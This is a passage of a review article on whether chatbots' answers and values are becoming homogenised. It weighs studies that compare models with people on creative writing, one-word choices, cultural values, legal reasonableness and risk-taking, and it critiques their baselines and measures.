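Jiang and colleagues also tested automated judges, including the reward models used in post-training and chatbots that grade other chatbots' answers. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each answer or pair of answers, and compared the average human rating with the automated scores. The scores matched the human average much less well for answers that people disagreed about, and for answers that people rated about equally. They worry that a reward model may score one of two equally popular answers higher, and that training will then push chatbots towards it.

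However, some of this drop would occur with any judge. When people disagree about a set of answers, the average ratings tend to cluster near the middle, and small differences between averages are hard to predict. The result shows that automated judges predict ratings of contested answers poorly, but it does not show that they favour the majority's taste.

### The re-examination

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor request with 15 mostly newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They added 11 other topics, such as love, travel and the internet, and collected 9,000 answers in all. A language model then recorded what each of the 750 time metaphors compared time to.

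A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Many other images appeared less often. (The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers contained several metaphors.) There was no second cluster around weaving. In the original researchers' data from 43 models, weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of answers and a river in 90.2 per cent.

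Even with this correction, the models' answers don't look varied. Much of the tail came from answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, which were concentrated in 5 of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river. But time is also an unusually uniform topic. Of the 12 topics, it was the least diverse on two measures of within-model variety and the third least diverse when the researchers pooled all the models' answers.

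A more general criticism is that the original study's only reference point was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a subject, a language and usually a format.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify the ideas, they either had a language model label the answers or grouped the embeddings automatically. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The share scoring above 0.8, the level described as convergence in the original study, was 20 per cent with labels and 32 per cent with grouping.

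Some similarity remains under this stricter test. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with sampling intended to increase variety. That is 3.1 times the 20 per cent and 1.9 times the 32 per cent. However, each of those pairs came from a single model, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of many models. The excess is therefore better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models write alike.

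Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request spreads the answers out. One of the five rewordings they tried told the model it was a poet known for startling images. That wording more than tripled a measure of how many directions the pooled answers spread in. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test the quality of the answers.

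Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, and argue only that the published evidence does not establish it. That evidence lacks a matched human baseline, meaning people's answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models that favour the image may simply be writing as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

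### Comparisons with human writing

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers resembled each other more than the people's did, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers. The answers were short lists, so shared habits of style could do little to inflate the measured similarity. However, all the models tested are now old.

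Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared longer answers. Volunteers, usually three per request, had already answered 390 requests in 13 languages. The researchers put the same requests to 23 models with publicly available weights. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

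All the figures in the table come from the same embedding model, though the requests and the chatbots differ between studies.

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas, written by models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
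| Same request, two models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, one model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Taken together, these figures imply that two models' answers to the same request are more similar than unrelated answers by 0.64, and that two people's answers to the same request are more similar by about 0.55. Most of the apparent convergence against the original baseline therefore occurs whenever anyone answers the same question. The remaining gap of about 0.09 between models and people is the better estimate of homogenisation.

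Even that estimate is uncertain, because the sample had only three people per request and the models' answers were about four times as long as the humans'. For repetition within a single model, Davey and colleagues showed that the gap with humans remains when every answer is cut to 500 characters, but they did not report this check for comparisons between models. They also did not test proprietary models, which are the ones most people use.

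### Similar in meaning, different in wording

A single similarity score also doesn't show which features of two texts are alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. It used at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests from the Artificial Hivemind collection.

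They expressed every measure as a distance, so that larger numbers mean greater differences, and then put the measures on a common scale:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) ÷ (random distance − within-model distance).

The random distance comes from pairs of answers picked at random across all requests and models. N is 1 if two models' answers differ no more than one model's repeated answers do, and 0 if they differ as much as the random pairs do.

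| Measure | Within one model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905. For BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share, N is (0.992 − 0.939) ÷ (0.992 − 0.837), or about 0.34. Changing models therefore makes little more difference to the embeddings than asking the same model again, although the word overlap shows that each model has phrases of its own that others rarely use.

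The random pairs in this formula are mostly answers to different requests, so the high value for embeddings has the same baseline problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Suppose answers to the same request that express different ideas were typically 0.30 apart. If this distance replaced the random distance of 0.895, N would be 0.124 ÷ 0.199, or about 0.62. That would indicate much less homogenisation, even though the models' answers would be exactly as far apart as before.

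Qiu and colleagues also checked which measures match human perception. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the answers differed in their definitions and structure, and people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5.

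### Whether models are growing more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models from different companies that came out at around the same time. When the models listed unusual uses for objects, the average embedding distance between paired models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over that period. On 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind collection, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

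Qiu and colleagues studied five model families, using one release per family from each year between 2024 and 2026. Texts from the same model mostly became more alike, with the distance between them changing significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and shrinking on 17 of those. The distance between texts from different models changed significantly on 21 measures, but it grew on 14 of those.

The two studies are consistent, because the embedding distance between models fell in both, by 10 per cent in Qiu and colleagues' study. Over the same period the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6 per cent. The models' answers seem to have become more similar in general topic but less similar in their specific points. The specific points matter more to someone seeking advice, and sentence matching is also closer to how people judge meaning. The count of 14 measures deserves less weight, because some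 of the largest increases were in how models open and close an answer, and those differences do not help a saver.

### One-word answers

If models are asked for a single word, a researcher can check whether their answers match exactly, without using embeddings or comparing style. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) began with 44 models in July 2026 and had grown to 105 by October. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", with an instruction to reply in one word. Each request was usually repeated eight times.

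In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total, such as oak, which made up 95 per cent of the trees. When asked to pick a word, the models picked "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Models that did not give the most common answer often gave the same alternative. For example, mustard accounted for 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup. The 87 models from the major labs were at least as uniform as the whole panel, so small or obscure models did not cause the pattern.

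Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with a published survey of American undergraduates from around 2004, long before chatbots could have influenced the answers. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' replies on average, compared with 36 per cent of the students' first responses. So that repetition within a model would not inflate the result, Parikh also gave each model one vote in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The models' votes were then as varied as if they had been split equally among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students.

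This comparison is the clearest evidence that different models make the same choices more often than people do. However, the two tasks were not identical, because the students had to list as many examples as they could and the models gave only one. The census also covers only questions where every answer is equally good and nobody's interests depend on the choice, such as naming a tree, so its results may not apply to decisions such as a patient's choice between treatments.

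Results from an earlier round of the census also suggest that rewording a prompt may have only a limited effect on variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but many switched to the same new answer, durian, which made up 44 per cent of the responses.

### Where in training the likeness appears

Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training, which lets researchers test whether post-training narrows answers. Parikh ran the 96 requests on three such series. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the panel's favourite was 23 per cent before post-training. It rose to 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences then raised it only to 58 per cent.

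Part of the first jump reflects a model learning to answer questions at all. Before post-training, the models in these series already ranked the panel's favourite above its rivals in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

Preference training mattered more with full-length answers. Qiu and colleagues compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 series and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Training on human ratings and similar preference data can therefore make models' answers more alike, but it acts on tendencies the models acquired earlier. The evidence covers only a few open models, and companies may train commercial chatbots differently.

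### How the baseline decides the verdict

The same answers from models can leave very different amounts of agreement to explain, depending on the baseline. If a researcher assumes that every category has its own natural favourite, and that each model independently names oak 95 per cent of the time, two models would both say oak about 90 per cent of the time, leaving almost no agreement to explain. Compared with the student survey, the same agreement looks extraordinary, because only 31 per cent of students named oak first and two of them would both do so about 10 per cent of the time.

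Jo and colleagues showed that allowing for difficulty removes much of the apparent excess agreement between models on multiple-choice questions. They also proved more generally that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers across a set of models, there is a baseline under which the models are independent, as long as it includes enough hidden features of the questions, such as difficulty or subject. A researcher can always explain agreement away by adding more of these features, so statistics alone cannot settle how many to allow.

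Jo and colleagues found two clusters in a set of 451 mostly open models. The clusters corresponded to who had built the models, not to overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as ordinary, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate further if the conclusion depends on the baseline. They consider it unclear what a suitable statistical baseline for free text would look like.

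Human baselines avoid that difficulty, but the result depends on which people are sampled. When asked to name a country, 66 per cent of the American students named the United States. The models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others, so they looked more varied than people. A sample of students from many countries would probably have reversed that result.

### Similar texts and different advice

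Even with a perfect baseline, embeddings are poor at detecting when similar texts give opposite advice. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their embedding similarity is 0.96. Inserting a negation into one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "Invest" and "do not invest" tend to appear near similar words. Newer general-purpose models have not fully solved the problem, according to tests in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025).

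Counting words would not help much either. "Put 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds" and "Put 40 per cent in shares and 60 per cent in bonds" contain the same words, but Anna and Ben would each strongly prefer one of them. A text comparison would also count two chatbots as varied if they recommended the same fund in different words.

To find out whether switching chatbots would change what Ben does with his money, a researcher has to record the recommendation itself. This was easy for Parikh because the whole answer was one word. With longer advice, the researcher first has to decide what counts as the same recommendation, and then ask the question again with Ben's wish for safety included.

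## Comparing the values in model answers with what people prefer

Chatbots that resemble each other could still suit most of their users. To find out whether they do, researchers have to ask people which answers they prefer and score the models' answers on the same scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison between 21 models and 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

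### The survey

Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions). *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey measures on which the dimensions are based, including the importance of God, trust in other people, national pride and views on abortion.

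The researchers chose 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or a summary of the events of 2020. For each one, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct model generated several short answers reflecting different values. The researchers picked three of these by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them, and included the model's default answer as a fourth option. About 70 per cent of the requests used the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

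One request was for help with a budget. The survival answer recommended cutting non-essential spending and putting at least 10 per cent of income into an emergency fund. The self-expression answer treated budgeting as a way to discover what brings joy and to pay for creative pursuits. The balanced answer combined a safety net with money for art supplies. The default answer suggested 50 per cent for necessities, 30 per cent for other spending and 20 per cent for savings and debt. Ben, the cautious saver, would probably pick the survival answer, whatever he thinks about religion or authority.

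The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country to match the population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the requests and chose one of the four answers to each.

### How people and models scored

Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of these scores. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other options.

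In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced point but spread into all four quadrants. The countries looked much alike. This is surprising, because the same two dimensions account for over 70 per cent of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). Zhang and colleagues suspect that requests for travel tips or writing help do not touch on the topics that divide nations. If so, a user's country does little to predict which of these answers they would like.

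The researchers then collected 20 answers to each request from each of the 21 models. They used GPT-4o as a judge to compare every answer with the balanced answer that people had seen and label which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. On the hand-labelled answers from the survey, its labels were correct 80 to 84 per cent of the time for secular-rational values and 88 to 91 per cent for self-expression, depending on the language.

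In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the quadrant that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues calculate that these scores match those of only 41 per cent of people.

### What the 41 per cent measures

To get the 41 per cent figure, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest scores were 0.55 and 0.60, someone who scored 0.54 and 0.90 would count as unrepresented despite being only 0.01 below one cut-off. Someone who scored 1 on both would count as represented even if every model scored far lower. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people who would be content with a model's answer.

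People's choices of the default answer are a more direct sign of contentment, and they suggest the opposite. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. When Zhang and colleagues restored these choices to the analysis, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country stayed on the survival side and the traditional dimension remained balanced.

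However, the default's popularity may have little to do with values. For a request about how to change a flat tyre, the default answer explained how to loosen the nuts, jack up the car and fit the spare. The survival answer was introduced as a step-by-step guide but contained no steps, and the self-expression answer described the job as potentially meditative.

Each person's score also depends on very few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 requests would have concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if split evenly. An American who chose the default 61 per cent of the time would have about three scored choices left on each dimension.

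Suppose people had no lasting preferences and picked at random among the three labelled answers. With three choices per dimension, 63 per cent of people would score 0.5 or more on a given dimension, and 40 per cent would do so on both. If the models' lowest scores were exactly 0.5, the models would appear to match 40 per cent of people under this method, almost the published figure.

The spread in people's scores reflects both lasting differences between them and chance, because each person made only a few choices. Chance affects a model's score much less, because the score averages about 21 requests per dimension. One way to separate lasting differences from chance would be to check whether people who favoured traditional answers on half of their requests also favoured them on the other half.

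The choice of answers could also exaggerate how much people's preferences vary. Some of the labelled answers were extreme, such as a traditional account of how mitochondria entered human cells that credited "the divine hand". Few people would get such an answer from a chatbot unless they asked for it, and even religious biology students might not want it.

The scoring also pushes models' scores towards the extremes. People scored 0.5 if they chose the balanced answer, but a model's answer scored 0.5 only if the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was equally confident both times. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one would usually score 1. The balanced answer on how the universe started, for example, focused on whether it makes sense to speak of a time before the beginning, so a plain account of the Big Bang would probably count as secular-rational.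 Part of the models' apparent agreement on values could therefore be a shared tendency to explain things plainly.

These problems affect the size of the mismatch more than its direction. All 21 models leaned the same way, a pattern that random scoring errors would not produce. But GPT-4o scored every answer, so a consistent bias in its scoring could produce it.

### Language and randomness

Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B wrote an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, it stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, so the difference is unlikely to come from poor scoring.

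This changes the default without adapting it to the user. An Indian who speaks both languages could get advice based on different values just by switching languages, even if what they want stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that determines how often a model picks less likely words. They tried several settings between zero and one and found that a higher temperature did not consistently widen the range of values in the answers. Even at a temperature of one, a set of four answers included one expressing traditional values for only 15 per cent of requests and one expressing survival values for 30 per cent, on average across the models.

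### When raters see only one kind of answer

This narrow range can carry over into training. Developers usually collect ratings by showing people several answers from existing models. Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater would like an answer that draws on faith, while another would prefer to be told that healing takes time. If all the answers are secular, the first rater can only pick the secular answer they like best. The reward model then can't learn from these comparisons that some people want a religious answer. If the newly trained chatbot supplies the answers for the next round of ratings, the gap can persist.

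Showing raters more answers is an inefficient remedy. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, and 15 per cent of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer, that chance would be about 4 per cent. Raters would then have to read about 23 answers for a 60 per cent chance of seeing a traditional one, and more if some requests almost never drew a traditional answer.

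Zhang and colleagues instructed a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. Average coverage rose from 15 to 60 per cent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 per cent for survival values, although the instruction named neither. The models could evidently express these values but rarely did so by default.

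### What the varied answers did for training

To test the effect on training, the researchers took requests from PRISM, an earlier collection of ratings from 1,500 people, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. One came from repeated sampling of a single Llama model, one from the 21 models that PRISM itself had used, and one from a single Llama model told to write diverse answers. They then adapted two Llama models towards each end of each dimension, using four methods:

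- Prompt steering adds ten examples of preferred answers to the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

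In these experiments, DPO and GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results for the larger of the two models and shows how often the judge found the adapted model's answers closer to the target value than the original model's. A result of 50 per cent means no change.

| Target and method | One model, repeated sampling | 21 models | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompt steering | 51% | 52% | 59% |
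| Traditional: supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Traditional: DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Traditional: GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |
| Survival: prompt steering | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| Survival: supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| Survival: DPO | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Survival: GRPO | 57% | 60% | 88% |

For the three training methods, deliberately diverse answers from one model were far more useful than answers from 21 models. However, steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples worked less well with the diverse answers (43 per cent) than with those from 21 models (49 per cent). Training towards secular-rational values reached only 55 to 70 per cent with diverse answers, perhaps because the models already leaned towards those values.

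The GPT-4o judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results in this experiment, with no human raters. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying they wanted to know whether models could learn a consistent preference through training, even an imperfect one. But the models could then score well by learning whatever the judge associates with a value.

Some of the sample answers suggest that this happened. One model trained towards traditional values began its advice on a sustainable garden with "For the Traditionalist" and recommended heirloom vegetables, natural materials and composting. Composting was already part of the usual advice, so the change was partly in presentation. Another model with the same target addressed its answer to the environmentally conscious. The diverse answers had probably opened with similar labels, and the models learned the format along with the values.

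### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. This time they told the model to leave out such openings. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same options. However, the raters were a highly educated group, and all had to know some English.

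Other researchers have begun to vary the options deliberately. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded the choices of 8,167 people playing story games in which software checked that the options at each step were distinct.

An outside test of Community Alignment gave mixed results. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the dataset and compared the model's answers with national profiles from a survey of middle managers. The answers moved moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. This is a hard test for the dataset because Zhang and colleagues had found large differences within countries but little difference between them for ordinary requests.

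Agarwal and colleagues also found that training can discard most of the variation in preferences, even when the data contain a wide range of them. They turned answers from a large international values survey into training examples for each country. The examples differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 78 per cent of the time. But the models trained for different countries kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' profiles after DPO, and 30 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

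### Newer models

The 21 models in the Community Alignment study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which newer models have replaced. No one appears to have directly replicated the study with models from 2026, but two related studies have compared newer models on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and power.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had similar priorities under a neutral prompt. Security, benevolence and universalism were the top three values in every model, and hedonism and power came last. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which forced eight models to choose between options, found slightly more variety. Universalism ranked first in four models and security in the other four, though both were in the top three for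 all eight.

Newer models therefore still seem to share much of their default ordering of values. These rankings do not show whether that ordering differs from people's, because they include no human answers for comparison. They also do not confirm that models neglect survival values, since security ranked near the top. They do not contradict that claim either, because the two scales define their terms differently.

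The models differed more when a prompt favoured a particular value, and even two models with similar defaults can respond very differently to the same kind of instruction. On the scale used in the six-model study, the score for power rose from −1.41 to 2.42 in Gemini 3, but only from −1.95 to −0.42 in GPT-5.6.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests how well Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models portray the values of 40 countries on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. It therefore measures the models' knowledge of those values rather than the values in their default advice.

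### Judging what is reasonable

Researchers do not need an automated judge of values when the answers are numbers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 people on 25 legal questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times.

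The table compares the models with the people who judged what was reasonable. The typical deviation is the median distance from the group's own median.

| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Typical deviation, people | Typical deviation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
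| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluter will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but the spread of their answers differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 25 questions. Across 22 of the questions, the models' typical deviation was smaller than people's on 13, equal on four and larger on five. The models were most clearly uniform on the question about a landlord's notice, which most answered with 24 hours. The researchers object that the models treated such matters as fixed rules, whereas the law leaves them to judgement.

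The researchers also see a tilt towards government and business in the longer detentions and lower safety spending. The models may instead have been repeating figures from statutes or standard contracts. The researchers did not design the questions to detect such a tilt.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates. The largest gap was for education, with an average similarity of 0.706 to graduates and 0.687 to people with less education. These differences are statistically significant, but the tests used thousands of simulated pairings of people and models, which makes even tiny gaps significant. The groups' own answers differed clearly in only three comparisons, including the one between men and women on what a reasonable interest rate is.

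Not all the variation among people reflects their values. Someone who has never hired a lawyer may not know what one costs. The models usually gave higher hourly fees than people did, perhaps because their answers drew on better information. How long a government may detain an immigrant is more plainly a question of values. The models' answers to that question varied more than people's did, but they centred on a figure nine times as high.

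## Comparing how much risk models and people take

Two chatbots can value security equally and still differ in how boldly they act. Researchers can detect this difference by giving models and people the same risky decision and recording what each does. Sun and colleagues did this with 100 people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4), all of which now have successors. They concluded that the models' risk attitudes fall in a narrow band near the human average. If so, none of these models would match the risk attitude of someone as cautious as Ben or as bold as Anna.

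### Perceived risk and decisions

Participants worked through three simulated tasks. In each one they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and, separately, made a decision.

| Task | Rating of danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | How often to move up or down, rather than forward, while the wind blows |
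| Assess an emergency patient whose condition changes | Risk to the patient | Urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent) |
| Invest in three assets after seeing their price histories | Risk in the market | How much to put in the low-, medium- and high-volatility assets |

Recording the two separately makes it possible to distinguish misjudging a danger from having a different attitude to risk. Triage decisions already had five levels. For the other two tasks, Sun and colleagues used a clustering program to sort everyone's decisions into five groups, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5).

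The drone task is the weakest of the three. The wind pushed the drone forwards or backwards along its route, so moving up or down could not counter the wind and mainly helped the drone get round walls. A pilot who met more walls could therefore count as more cautious. Participants also rated the danger only after the flight, when a collision might already have changed how they judged it.

### From decisions to a curve

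Sun and colleagues used ordered logistic regression to estimate how each participant's decisions changed with perceived danger. If x is the danger rating divided by 100, the model is

log-odds of a decision at level k or below = θₖ − βx.

The four thresholds, θ₁ to θ₄, determine how cautious the participant is overall, and β determines how strongly decisions respond to danger. A negative β means that more danger leads to more caution.

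An invented investor has β = −6 and thresholds of −6, −4, −2 and 0. At a danger rating of 50, x is 0.5 and the four log-odds are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The chances that the decision is at or below levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 5, 27, 73 and 95 per cent. Subtracting each chance from the next gives the chances of levels 1 to 5, which are 5, 22, 46, 22 and 5 per cent. The expected decision is 3.0. Repeating the calculation at other danger ratings gives a curve of expected decisions. The table adds a bolder investor, whose thresholds are all 2 lower.

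| Danger rating | Expected decision, first investor | Expected decision, bolder investor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 75 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Area under the curve | 3.00 | 3.86 |

The area under the curve measures risk attitude. It equals the average expected decision over all danger ratings from 0 to 100, so it lies between 1 and 5, and a higher value means a participant more willing to take risks.

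This measure assumes that everyone uses the danger scale in the same way. Suppose a third investor holds the same portfolio as the first in every market but always rates the danger 20 points higher. The third investor's area is then 3.53, well above the first's 3.00. The area also covers the whole scale, so if a participant only gave ratings between 40 and 60, most of the curve is extrapolation.

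### What the six models did

To check whether the models behaved consistently, Sun and colleagues repeated identical situations 30 times. Most models gave similar danger ratings each time and made similar decisions at similar ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, making its most common decision 99.7 per cent of the time at a given level of perceived danger. Grok 4 did so 80 per cent of the time overall and 66 per cent in triage. Qwen3 Max made consistent decisions, but its danger ratings for the same drone flight conditions varied by about half their average.

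Each model then completed 100 varied trials of each task. The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Rank | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order in all three tasks. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so three random rankings would all agree only once in 14,400 times. Any of the six models could have been the one left out, which raises the chance to at most 1 in 2,400. The five models therefore seem to have consistent differences in risk attitude, at least across these tasks. Grok 4 took the most risk in the piloting task but the least in triage and investment, so a test in one area would have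 given a misleading picture of it in another.

### Whether the models' range is narrow

Sun and colleagues plotted the models' scores alongside those of the 100 people to show how far apart the models are, which the ranking does not show. The people's scores ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models' scores clustered near the middle.

Six people will usually span a smaller range of risk attitudes than 100 people. If risk attitudes follow a normal distribution, six people chosen at random span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and 100 people span about 5.0. The average of the six would also usually fall close to the average of the whole group. We would therefore expect six models to form a small cluster near the middle even if models were as diverse as people.

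Measurement error may widen the human range further. Sun and colleagues do not report how many trials each person completed, but they capped each task at 15 minutes. Someone who did 100 trials would have had nine seconds for each, and a single drone flight could take up to 100 moves. People probably completed far fewer flights than the models did, which would make their scores noisier.

Suppose that people and models are equally diverse, with a true standard deviation of 0.30 on the five-point scale, and that a score based on one trial has a random error of 1 point. The error would shrink to 0.10 with 100 trials per model, but only to 0.32 with 10 trials per person. The measured standard deviations would then be 0.32 for the models and 0.44 for the people. Six models would span about 0.8 points and 100 people about 2.2, so people would appear almost three times as varied despite being equally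 diverse.

Sun and colleagues report no test of the difference in spread. A simple test would repeatedly draw six people at random and count how often their spread is as small as the models', ideally using the same number of trials for each person and model. The researchers have published their trial data, so others could run this test. With six models, though, a standard test would detect a difference only if the models' standard deviation was less than about half the people's.

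The paper also describes the models as having "markedly different baseline risk profiles". Both descriptions could be true, since models can differ clearly from each other but still less than people do. But the published figures are much better evidence for the ranking than for the narrow band.

### Gambles with known odds

Other researchers have used gambles with stated odds, which avoid the need for the danger scale. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered nine recent models a choice between a sure number of tokens, varied from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent, the amount it treats as worth the same as the gamble.

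A risk-neutral model, which chooses only by the average outcome, values this gamble at 10 tokens. In practice such a model rejected 9 tokens and accepted 10, so it scored about 9.5. A clearly lower score indicates caution. The table shows the results when the models chose for themselves and when they chose for a person whose preferences they had to estimate.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
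|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
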